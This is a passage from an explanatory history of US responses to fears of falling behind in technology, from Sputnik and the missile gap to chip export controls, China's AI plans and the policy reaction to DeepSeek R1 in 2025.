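The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the later ones from the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). Measured against the September estimate, the CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was six to 15 times too high, and the Air Force's was eight to 20 times too high. The true number was probably below ten.

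The Air Force, which stood to get the most new bombers and missiles, always gave the highest estimate. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The CIA essay attributes the dispute to a lack of information, though the estimates also fit each service's interests. The lack of information lasted until late 1961, when secret agents, intercepted communications and photographs settled the question. As late as June 1961, the official estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, and individual agencies' figures ranged from "a few" to 125, according to the Office of the Historian.

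American analysts had assumed that the Soviets would build their first ICBM in large numbers. But the missile was too cumbersome, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few while they developed a better one. They already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within range of Europe. So the Soviet missile force was large, but it couldn't do much damage to American nuclear forces.

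Kennedy had been president for eight months when the September estimate arrived. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had privately told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. In March Kennedy still asked Congress to speed up the Polaris submarine missile and the Minuteman ICBM, both begun under Eisenhower. The build-up continued after September, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

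Officials had some reason to continue, because even in the new estimate, Soviet launchers would increase about fivefold in two years. Politics probably mattered too. Kennedy had campaigned on closing the missile gap, and the Air Force wanted more Minuteman missiles than McNamara would buy.

Later in the 1960s American analysts made the opposite mistake. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. Mistaken American fears of a Soviet lead therefore probably helped cause the Soviet build-up, although the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was another cause.

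### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. It would have many processors working at once, and it would draw conclusions from facts and rules that programmers gave it instead of following step-by-step instructions. Japanese companies were already taking the memory chip market from American ones, and many Americans feared that artificial intelligence would be next.

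American companies reacted first. William Norris, founder of the computer maker Control Data, had long argued that companies should share the cost of research. Early in 1982, a few months after Japan announced its plan, he brought competitors together, and they formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Firms that cooperated this way risked antitrust lawsuits in which a court could award three times the actual damage. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 limited awards to the actual damage for joint research ventures that notified the government, and required courts to weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition.

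The government's own programme was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA began in 1983. The Defense Department spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, more than twice the roughly $400 million that the Japanese government spent on the Fifth Generation. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted such a large programme, and Japan's plans helped persuade Congress to support it. DARPA also promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, Air Force pilots a computerised assistant and the Navy a battle-management system.

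Nobody in 1982 could have known whether the fear was justified, because the Japanese computer was only a plan. The Japanese researchers built working machines, but hardly anyone bought them because ordinary processors had improved so quickly that specialised ones were no longer worth the money. The American programme didn't produce the intelligent machines it had promised, and DARPA cut its AI work sharply in the late 1980s. The programme's work on parallel computers was more successful.

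### The Earth Simulator

In June 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator entered the TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers, in first place. NEC built it to model the climate and the inside of the Earth. It ran the list's standard test at 35.9 trillion calculations a second. The previous leader, ASCI White, at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had reached 7.2 trillion.

That made the Earth Simulator five times as fast as ASCI White, although its theoretical top speed was just over three times as high. On the test, the Earth Simulator reached nearly 90% of its top speed and ASCI White about 60%. NEC had used vector processors, which apply the same operation to a row of numbers at once. American manufacturers had mostly given these up for cheaper chips designed for business computers. Jack Dongarra, one of the scientists who compile the TOP500, called the Japanese machine "Computenik".

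Congress responded with the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 November 2004. It authorised $165 million over three years but didn't oblige Congress to spend it. Government laboratories and computer scientists had for years wanted more money for the fastest machines, and a presidential advisory committee had recommended it in 1999.

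By the time Bush signed the law, the United States was back in first place. IBM's Blue Gene/L had topped the list published earlier that month. IBM had begun its Blue Gene research in 1999, and the Energy Department had ordered Blue Gene/L in 2002. That contract covered two machines and cost $290 million, far more than the new law authorised.

### Scares that led to little

These four cases are a biased sample, because a scare that produced no agency or law is easy to forget. People remember Sputnik partly because NASA and DARPA still exist. Historians who study only the scares that led to government action will conclude that the government always responds.

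The TOP500 is a partial remedy because it has appeared twice a year since 1993 and records every change of leader, whether or not it concerned policymakers in Washington. Between 2010 and 2020, five more Japanese or Chinese machines took first place, and none prompted a law of its own.

In November 2010, Tianhe-1A became the first Chinese machine to rank as the world's fastest supercomputer. It was about 46% faster than the best American machine, although it used American processors from Intel and Nvidia. Two months later, President Obama mentioned China's fast computer in his State of the Union address and spoke of "our generation's Sputnik moment", but Congress passed no supercomputing law. In June 2013, days after another Chinese machine took first place, Representative Randy Hultgren introduced the American Super Computing Leadership Act to strengthen a 2004 supercomputing law. The bill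 failed, but parts of it reappeared in a broader energy research law in 2018.

The toughest response was to try to hold China back. In February 2015 the Commerce Department cut off the supply of American processors to the university that had developed Tianhe-1A and to three Chinese supercomputing centres by putting them on the Entity List. Officials cited suspected nuclear weapons work, and it would be hard to argue that they were reacting to the loss of first place four years earlier.

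People stayed calm partly because the Energy Department already had faster computers on the way, and an American machine was back in first place by June 2012. The department also had faster computers on the way in 2020, when Japan's Fugaku took first place. Few people outside the field were alarmed, though Fugaku was nearly three times as fast as the best American machine. That lead was smaller than the Earth Simulator's but much larger than Tianhe-1A's.

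### Did Washington respond to beliefs or to facts?

The delays below run from the event that started each scare. For the missile gap, that is the Gaither report.

| Scare | Was the rival ahead? | Main response and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik (October 1957) | In large rockets, but not in technology generally | ARPA, 4 months; NASA law, 10 months; education law, 11 months |
| Missile gap (November 1957) | No | Kennedy's faster missile programme, 3 years 4 months |
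| Fifth Generation (announced October 1981) | No, as it turned out | MCC, 10 months; Strategic Computing, 2 years; antitrust law, 3 years |
| Earth Simulator (June 2002) | Yes, in supercomputing speed | Supercomputing law, 2 years 5 months |
| Tianhe-1A (November 2010) | Yes, narrowly | No law; Entity List, 4 years 3 months |

The United States spent the most in response to Sputnik and the missile gap, where claims that it had fallen behind were partly or wholly false, and the least in response to the two supercomputers that really were faster. The first two scares were about nuclear attack, while the supercomputers mattered mostly for prestige and research. That difference in stakes could explain the difference in spending by itself, so the pattern doesn't necessarily show that Washington responded to beliefs more than to facts.

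A better test is a case in which beliefs and facts changed at different times. Before October 1957, the government knew that a Soviet satellite was coming and did almost nothing. Officials learned fairly little from the launch of Sputnik that month, but it changed what the public and Congress believed, and the government acted within weeks. The defence analyst Richard Van Atta writes that Sputnik doesn't look like a particularly significant technical achievement in retrospect, but that its psychological and political effect was massive.

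Fear in Congress was enough to produce the laws. Eisenhower signed them even though he never thought the country had fallen behind in any way that required a crash programme.

The missile gap doesn't fit the theory well, because officials kept building missiles after they stopped believing the gap existed. Believing that the country is behind seems to explain why a response starts more than why it continues. Once Congress has funded a programme, and companies and military services depend on it, a corrected estimate may not be enough to stop it.

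The beliefs had some basis. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM, and for four years nobody could count its launchers, so it was reasonable to prepare for more missiles than it turned out to have. The United States has also responded to actual losses. After Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips, it negotiated a trade agreement with Japan in 1986 and from 1987 gave about $100 million a year to Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers.

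### Were the plans already drafted?

The other common generalisation is that a shock mostly leads to action on plans already drafted. This fits most of what Washington did. Before Sputnik, von Braun had his rocket, Hill and Elliott had been trying for years to pass education bills, and Polaris was under way. Kahn wanted a computing programme before he could cite Japan as a reason for one, and IBM was working on Blue Gene before the Earth Simulator ran.

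But the people who had been waiting didn't always get what they wanted. The education lobby had asked for funding for school buildings and teachers' salaries, but it got funding for physics lessons and student loans instead, because those were easier to justify as defence.

Having a plan ready wasn't enough either. The Gaither committee delivered a detailed proposal for fallout shelters a month after Sputnik, when public fear was at its height, but the government built very few of them. The Air Force and the Navy backed the missiles, whereas no powerful organisation wanted to run shelters.

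The generalisation is also hard to disprove. People in Washington have proposed nearly everything at some point, so a historian can find a forerunner for almost any law. Even ARPA, the best candidate for something new, had forerunners in the special missile offices that the military services set up between 1954 and 1956.

In the first year, a government relies mostly on existing plans and organisations, because nothing else is ready. Larger and newer projects depend on the fear of falling behind lasting longer. At the National Security Council meeting six days after Sputnik, Arthur Larson, the head of the US Information Agency, asked whether the country had any plans to put a person in orbit or reach the moon. Eisenhower replied that the country couldn't try to beat the Soviets at everything. Three and a half years later, after the Soviets had embarrassed the United States again, Kennedy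 committed it to a moon landing.

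## How did fear of falling behind shape US AI policy from 2016 to 2024?

An American company caused the first national scare over AI, in China. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top player. On 20 July China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Americans who feared that their own country would fall behind then used the plan as one of their main pieces of evidence.

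### AlphaGo and China's plan

Two professors who advised the Chinese government said that the AlphaGo games had spurred politicians to invest in AI, according to an article republished by the Center for a New American Security (2017). The investor Kai-Fu Lee writes in *AI Superpowers* that China's national AI plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game against AlphaGo.

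But the match against Ke can't have been the main cause, because two months is very little time to write a national strategy. Lee Sedol's defeat, which came at least ten years earlier than experts had expected, is a better candidate. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) concluded that his defeat had "in part" prompted the decision to draw up a plan.

Some of the ideas were older still. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed AI project called China Brain and said that military funding would be welcome. The Diplomat wrote that the 2017 plan resembled Li's proposal and that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent might have helped to shape it. The Chinese government had also issued a three-year AI action plan in May 2016. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, the State Council chose the science ministry to lead the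 work because of that ministry's earlier AI programmes. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority for the Chinese government, but much of the plan's content already existed, as much of the US response to Sputnik had before the launch.

### How Americans read it

China's 2017 AI plan was much less warlike than Axios' headline about it, *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Beijing aimed to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Specialists who read the plan closely were calmer. The legal scholar Rogier Creemers called it "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning" in his part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, likewise saw old-school planning "with a Futuristic Twist".

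In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely later used market figures to argue that the plan was modest. Beijing wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely converted to about $190 billion. A commercial forecast put the American AI market that year at $224 billion, so China could meet its target and still have a smaller industry than the United States. But the comparison leaves out a second target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries, and China's leaders plainly wanted to be first.

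Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, accepted the dates in China's plan. In November 2017 he told a Washington audience that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate AI industries by 2030. The 2025 prediction was his own interpretation, since the plan called for breakthroughs by that year, not an overall lead.

The defence act of August 2018 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Schmidt chaired. The same law contained the Export Control Reform Act, which drew much less attention but gave the Commerce Department the powers it used against China's chip industry four years later.

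### The National Security Commission on AI

The NSCAI had 15 members, including executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and published its final report on 1 March 2021. Schmidt and his vice-chairman, the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, gave the main message in the commission's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners judged China to be a peer in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications, but they didn't think the United States had already lost the lead. The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021) concluded from the report that China could soon replace the United States as the leader.

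The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for about $40 billion a year in federal spending on AI research. Civilian research would get $32 billion of that by 2026, after doubling every year from $2 billion in 2022, and the Pentagon would get the other $8 billion. The commissioners called the $40 billion a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. They compared the effort to building the interstate highways and expected the government to eventually spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Several commissioners worked for companies that would sell the government much of the computing power. That doesn't make them wrong, but the Air Force's missile estimates are a reason to keep their financial interest in mind.

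Congress and two administrations carried out some of the programme:

| What the NSCAI wanted | What had happened by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research | Not funded. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked for the same sum again |
| Public money for American chip factories | Law. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52 billion for chips |
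| A new National Technology Foundation | Law in a weaker form. The same act set up a technology directorate inside the existing National Science Foundation |
| Shared computing power for academic researchers | Partly. Congress created a task force, and a pilot began in January 2024 |
| A second National Defense Education Act | Not passed |
| A technology council led by the vice president | Not created |
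| Tighter controls on chipmaking machines for China | Done by regulation from October 2022, with Japan and the Netherlands joining in 2023 |

The chip factories, the best-funded item on this list, had strong support before the commission reported. Members of Congress had introduced a bill for them in June 2020, Intel and several states wanted the plants, and in 2021 a chip shortage was halting car production. The research money and the education law had no comparable support, even though the education law reused the name that had made a 1958 education bill hard to vote against.

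### "Already a done deal"

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan went further than the NSCAI, telling the Financial Times that the contest was already over and that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years". Chaillan had been the Air Force's first chief software officer and had resigned the month before, partly in protest at how slowly the armed forces were modernising. He also described the cyber defences of some government departments as being at "kindergarten level". DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) repeated that phrase to readers abroad.

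The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, replied that Chaillan was "entitled to his views", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon not conceding AI and cyber dominance to China*. The Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, called the claim "absolutely not true". But a China specialist at the research firm GlobalData told Verdict that Chaillan was right, because Beijing could draw on its abundant data and its surveillance state. Verdict also noted that Chaillan was listed as the founder of a company that sold cybersecurity to federal agencies.

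Chaillan drew on his three years inside the Pentagon. He was well placed to criticise the armed forces' ability to use AI, the fifth kind of lead, but he offered little evidence about which country had the better models or chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Is Still Possible* was the most useful reply because it examined what being first in AI applications would mean and whether it mattered. The interview made headlines for about a week, and no law or programme seems to have resulted from it.

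### Sullivan's change of doctrine

Officials who thought the United States was ahead made the largest policy change of the period. Sullivan (2022) announced it at a technology summit on 16 September, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the government had previously used a "sliding scale", under which the United States had to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (which calculate and store data, respectively).

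The old approach was still taken seriously. Eighteen months earlier, the NSCAI had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

The difference between the two doctrines grows with time. Suppose that a new generation of chips arrives every two years and is twice as fast as the last. If the rule lets China buy chips two generations old, its chips are always a quarter as fast as the best. If the government instead freezes the limit at its 2022 level, China's chips are a quarter as fast as the best in 2022, an eighth in 2024 and a sixteenth in 2026. A frozen limit widens the gap only if China can't make better chips itself, so the government has to control chipmaking machines too.

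Sullivan gave two reasons for the change. The first was that computing was a "force multiplier" for other technologies, including military ones. The second was that the sanctions imposed on Russia earlier that year had shown export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time, as well as prevent the spread of a technology. He said the sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment.

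### The October 2022 controls

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department turned the doctrine into rules. They had four main parts:

1. Companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, and the department would normally refuse.
2. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology. Without this, TSMC could have gone on making them in Taiwan for Chinese customers.
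3. Companies needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. For logic chips, the line was roughly the technology that the leading manufacturers had introduced in 2014 and 2015.
4. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help those factories, so American engineers had to stop work at Chinese plants almost at once.

The limit on AI chips applied only to chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800. This score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, which many companies then used to train large models, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992 and its data rate was exactly 600 gigabytes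 a second, so it narrowly met both conditions.

Nvidia needed only a month to find a way round this. It offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The department dropped the data-rate condition in October 2023, and that caught the A800 as well. For a year, then, the "as large as possible" doctrine had allowed Chinese labs to buy chips that were nearly as good as the restricted ones. (Washington has changed the limits several times since 2025.)

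No Chinese breakthrough on the scale of Sputnik prompted these rules. They came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field were following AI models. The closest thing to a shock was a finding in July 2022 that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made a chip with a 7-nanometre process. Few had expected this, but TSMC had been selling 7-nanometre chips since 2018. In his later essay, Sullivan wrote that Washington had long treated the American lead as durable and perhaps self-sustaining. The officials of 2022 still thought the United States was ahead, but they no longer believed its lead would last by itself.

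The best evidence on how far ahead the United States was comes from two years later. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China, cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. For AI models, industry insiders estimated a lag of a year or more in February 2024, and Alibaba's chairman estimated two years or more that April. The controls may have added to the gap by then.

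The export controls also had drawbacks and loopholes, which the commission described. Chinese firms bought $42.5 billion of chipmaking equipment from abroad in 2023, more than firms from any other country, and were on course to exceed that in 2024. The controls had pushed the Chinese chip industry to develop faster. And iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was able to rent the A100s it couldn't buy, because renting computing power doesn't involve importing chips. The commission still thinks the policy worked. In its 2026 report, it named American export restrictions as the main reason for China's shortage of computing power, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

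### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made the most ambitious proposal of the period. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

The commission proposed two specific measures. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would fund those contracts. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system the Pentagon uses to direct industrial production. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others, so a data centre with this rating could get transformers, for example, before ordinary customers. The commission didn't name a sum, and Martina and Tong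 (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported that the commission hadn't offered a specific investment strategy.

The evidence that China was racing to build AGI was thin. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Obsolete pointed out that the nearly 800-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States pursue it. The chapter on technology does show that Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI and was spending heavily, but that isn't the same as a crash programme to build AGI. In the same chapter, the commissioners found that the United States led in AI models, chips and total computing power, and that censorship might hold Chinese models back.

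Lovely also found mistakes that suggest nobody with much technical knowledge had checked the text. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. Its definition of AGI requires systems to be both "as good as or better than" people and better than the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear when the programme would have succeeded.

Lovely compared all this to the missile gap. The parallel is imperfect, because politicians in 1960 said that the Soviet Union was ahead, while the commissioners of 2024 wanted a crash programme even though they said that China was behind. One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, explained why in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

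This argument has some merit. American intelligence took four years to count the Soviet missiles, and an AI lab is easier to hide than a missile launcher. But the argument would justify a crash programme whatever the evidence showed, since a lack of signs of a Chinese project would only mean that the surprise was still to come. It also ignores the possibility that the programme would cause the race. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, cited a physicist's account of meetings in China in 2024. According to the physicist, nobody there seemed interested in an AI arms race, because they expected to catch up cheaply a few years after any American breakthrough. An American Manhattan Project might have changed their minds. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two, which the commissioners had not explained.

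Congress didn't create the programme. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken described lawmakers as busy with the "alligators closest to the boat" while the commission looks further ahead, which is probably part of the reason. Another is that American companies were already spending far more on AI than Congress was likely to provide. A year later, the commission's first priority for 2025 was instead a new agency for export controls and sanctions, as The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported, and its comments on the AI race were in a classified annex.

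The defence act of December 2025 included a smaller measure that resembles the proposal. It told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the committee's subject as the military implications of AGI. The committee meets every quarter, and its report is due by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

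The other is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and officials likened to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is to use AI to speed up science, not to build AGI. Congress had appropriated $150 million for partnerships of this kind between national laboratories and companies, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025). By July 2026, federal commitments had passed $5 billion across more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* objected to the comparison because "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26".

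## What did Washington do after DeepSeek R1?

In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 caused the first American scare over a particular Chinese model. Within ten days, members of Congress had proposed tighter chip controls, a ban on Chinese AI in government and an almost complete separation of the two countries' AI industries. By the end of the year, Congress had banned DeepSeek's models from military systems, but President Trump had decided to let Chinese companies buy much better American chips than they could when R1 came out.

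### The shock

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day Trump returned to the White House. Investors reacted on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion, according to Kahn's *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (2025). Meyer (2025) put the loss across all US stocks at over $1 trillion. Trump told House Republicans the same day that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call for our industries". According to Nolan's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), he also called cheaper AI "a positive" because American companies might get the same results without "spending billions and billions".

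The supposed cost of building R1, about $6 million, alarmed investors more than any other figure. CyberScoop pointed out that this covered only the final training run. The number comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model it turned into R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a figure that also appears in Nvidia records the House Select Committee on China (2026) obtained. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, which gives $5.6 million.

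The $6 million cost of the training run leaves out salaries, failed experiments, the purchase of the chips, and the further training that produced R1. Claims Journal (2025) reported that lawmakers, relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis, said DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. If all of them were as fast as an H800, together they could have finished the run in less than two days.

DeepSeek had published the V3 paper in December, a month before the crash. As with Sputnik, people became alarmed well after the facts were available.

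Investors sold Nvidia shares because they thought good models might soon need far fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. Nvidia (2025) reported that its revenue in the quarter to 27 April was 69% higher than a year earlier. Customers had ordered many of those chips before R1, but revenue showed no sign of the collapse investors had feared.

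### Policies that came first

Several policies that look like responses to R1 came before the crash. On 21 January, the day after R1's release, Trump announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and others to build data centres. A project of that size must have been arranged before R1 came out. On 23 January he signed an executive order on AI that gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The AI Action Plan of 23 July therefore followed a timetable he had set before the crash.

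President Biden's chip-diffusion rule came out a week before R1. It sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. It also banned exports of the most powerful closed models' weights to the lowest tier, which included China, but exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Ten months later the administration had not replaced it, and Freifeld reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026) that the Commerce Department had just withdrawn its latest draft.

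### First reactions in Congress

On 29 January, two days after the crash, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill to decouple American AI from China. It would have banned trade in AI technology with China, joint research with Chinese companies and investment in Chinese AI. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) linked the bill directly to DeepSeek. The bill had no cosponsors, as Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025) noted, and Congress didn't pass it.

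The same day, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China (2025), sent the White House a more practical list of requests. They asked for controls on the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could still sell to China, and for stricter licensing in countries that might be passing chips on to China. They also wanted to stop federal agencies from buying Chinese AI, and to keep it out of critical infrastructure by using an existing order that lets the Commerce Department block risky foreign technology. Trump had already ordered a general review of export controls on 20 January, so the two lawmakers were partly using DeepSeek to influence that review.

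The fastest response was to ban DeepSeek from government devices. By the end of January, House officials had told congressional offices not to use it (Li, *US Congress Bans DeepSeek Use in Offices*, 2025). Texas barred it from state devices on 31 January, and in February two House members introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices. R1 plainly caused these bans, since few officials had used DeepSeek before. The bans were easy to copy from those on TikTok a few years earlier.

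The House committee published its investigation, "DeepSeek Unmasked", on 16 April. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) summarises four findings: DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, censored its answers, had very probably distilled American models, and appeared to use tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. The evidence was strongest for the first finding, because DeepSeek said in its own privacy policy that it stored user data in China. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said only that DeepSeek "may" have got the chips by evading export controls.

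The House committee wanted more money for export-control enforcement and rewards for people who report violations. It also suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*. Congress later adopted a narrower version of the purchasing ban.

### The H20 licence and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 after the October 2023 rules stopped it from selling China the A800 and H800, which it had designed to get around earlier limits. The H20 is slow at training models but good at inference (running a finished model to answer users). R1 made the chip more valuable because cheap DeepSeek models were popular in China and companies there needed hardware to run them.

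Officials had considered restricting the H20 long before R1. Biden's staff recommended a restriction, but his administration left office without imposing one, The Edge Singapore reported. In late January, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that senior officials had discussed the topic for over half a year and that DeepSeek "highlights it" (via Arab News). In February, Hawley and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren jointly called for the restriction.

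Washington's decision-making was erratic. The Bureau of Industry and Security had lost senior staff, which slowed the work. On 4 April, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. On 9 April, Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) reported that the White House had put the restriction on hold after Nvidia promised new American data centres. But that same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China.

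Nvidia made the requirement public on 15 April and expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments, though the charge turned out to be $4.5 billion. The official reason was that China might use the H20 in supercomputers, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The government didn't mention DeepSeek. R1 probably made the restriction a higher priority, but the trade war with China was escalating at the same time, and the proposal was ready for any president to adopt.

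The long delay had also given Chinese companies time to stock up. They reportedly bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Most of that must have been orders, since Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April.

The restriction lasted three months. In mid-July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", referring to an agreement under which China would resume exporting rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi objected. The Commerce Department had already lifted its May restrictions on chip-design software on 2 July, according to S&P Global.

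Lutnick also argued that the United States should keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) contrasted this with Sullivan's doctrine of keeping the largest possible lead. China had found something that Washington, at least for the moment, wanted more than a slightly larger lead in AI.

### Measures that officials blocked

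DeepSeek probably influenced the parts of the AI Action Plan on open-weight models and on tests of Chinese AI. Some officials wanted to go much further. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that the administration considered in 2025 and dropped:

- The Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List.
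- In the summer, it circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models, based on its powers to protect supply chains.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese labs.
- The White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

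The draft rules resembled the use of supply-chain powers that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had requested in January. An Entity List designation would have worked less directly. It doesn't by itself stop anyone from downloading a model, but many companies' lawyers would have advised against using it.

According to Axios, officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation killed all four. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, was an important voice on that side. American companies liked the Chinese models because they were cheap. One Axios source said that leading AI labs or their allies came to the administration every few months with a new idea for banning open-source competitors.

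This account comes from unnamed people who spoke in July 2026, when the same argument had started again over another Chinese model, so they had reasons to describe the earlier fight in a way that helped their side. But the outcome isn't in doubt. The Express Tribune's *Trump administration mulls ban on Chinese AI firm DeepSeek* (2025) cited an April 2025 New York Times report that the administration might stop DeepSeek from buying Nvidia chips and Americans from using its services. The administration imposed no such ban in 2025, and DeepSeek was still not on the blacklist when The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* appeared in 2026.

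### Two decisions in December

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to approved customers in China. The government would take 25% of the revenue, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The permission didn't cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or its upcoming Rubin chips, as Boak reported in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’* (2025).

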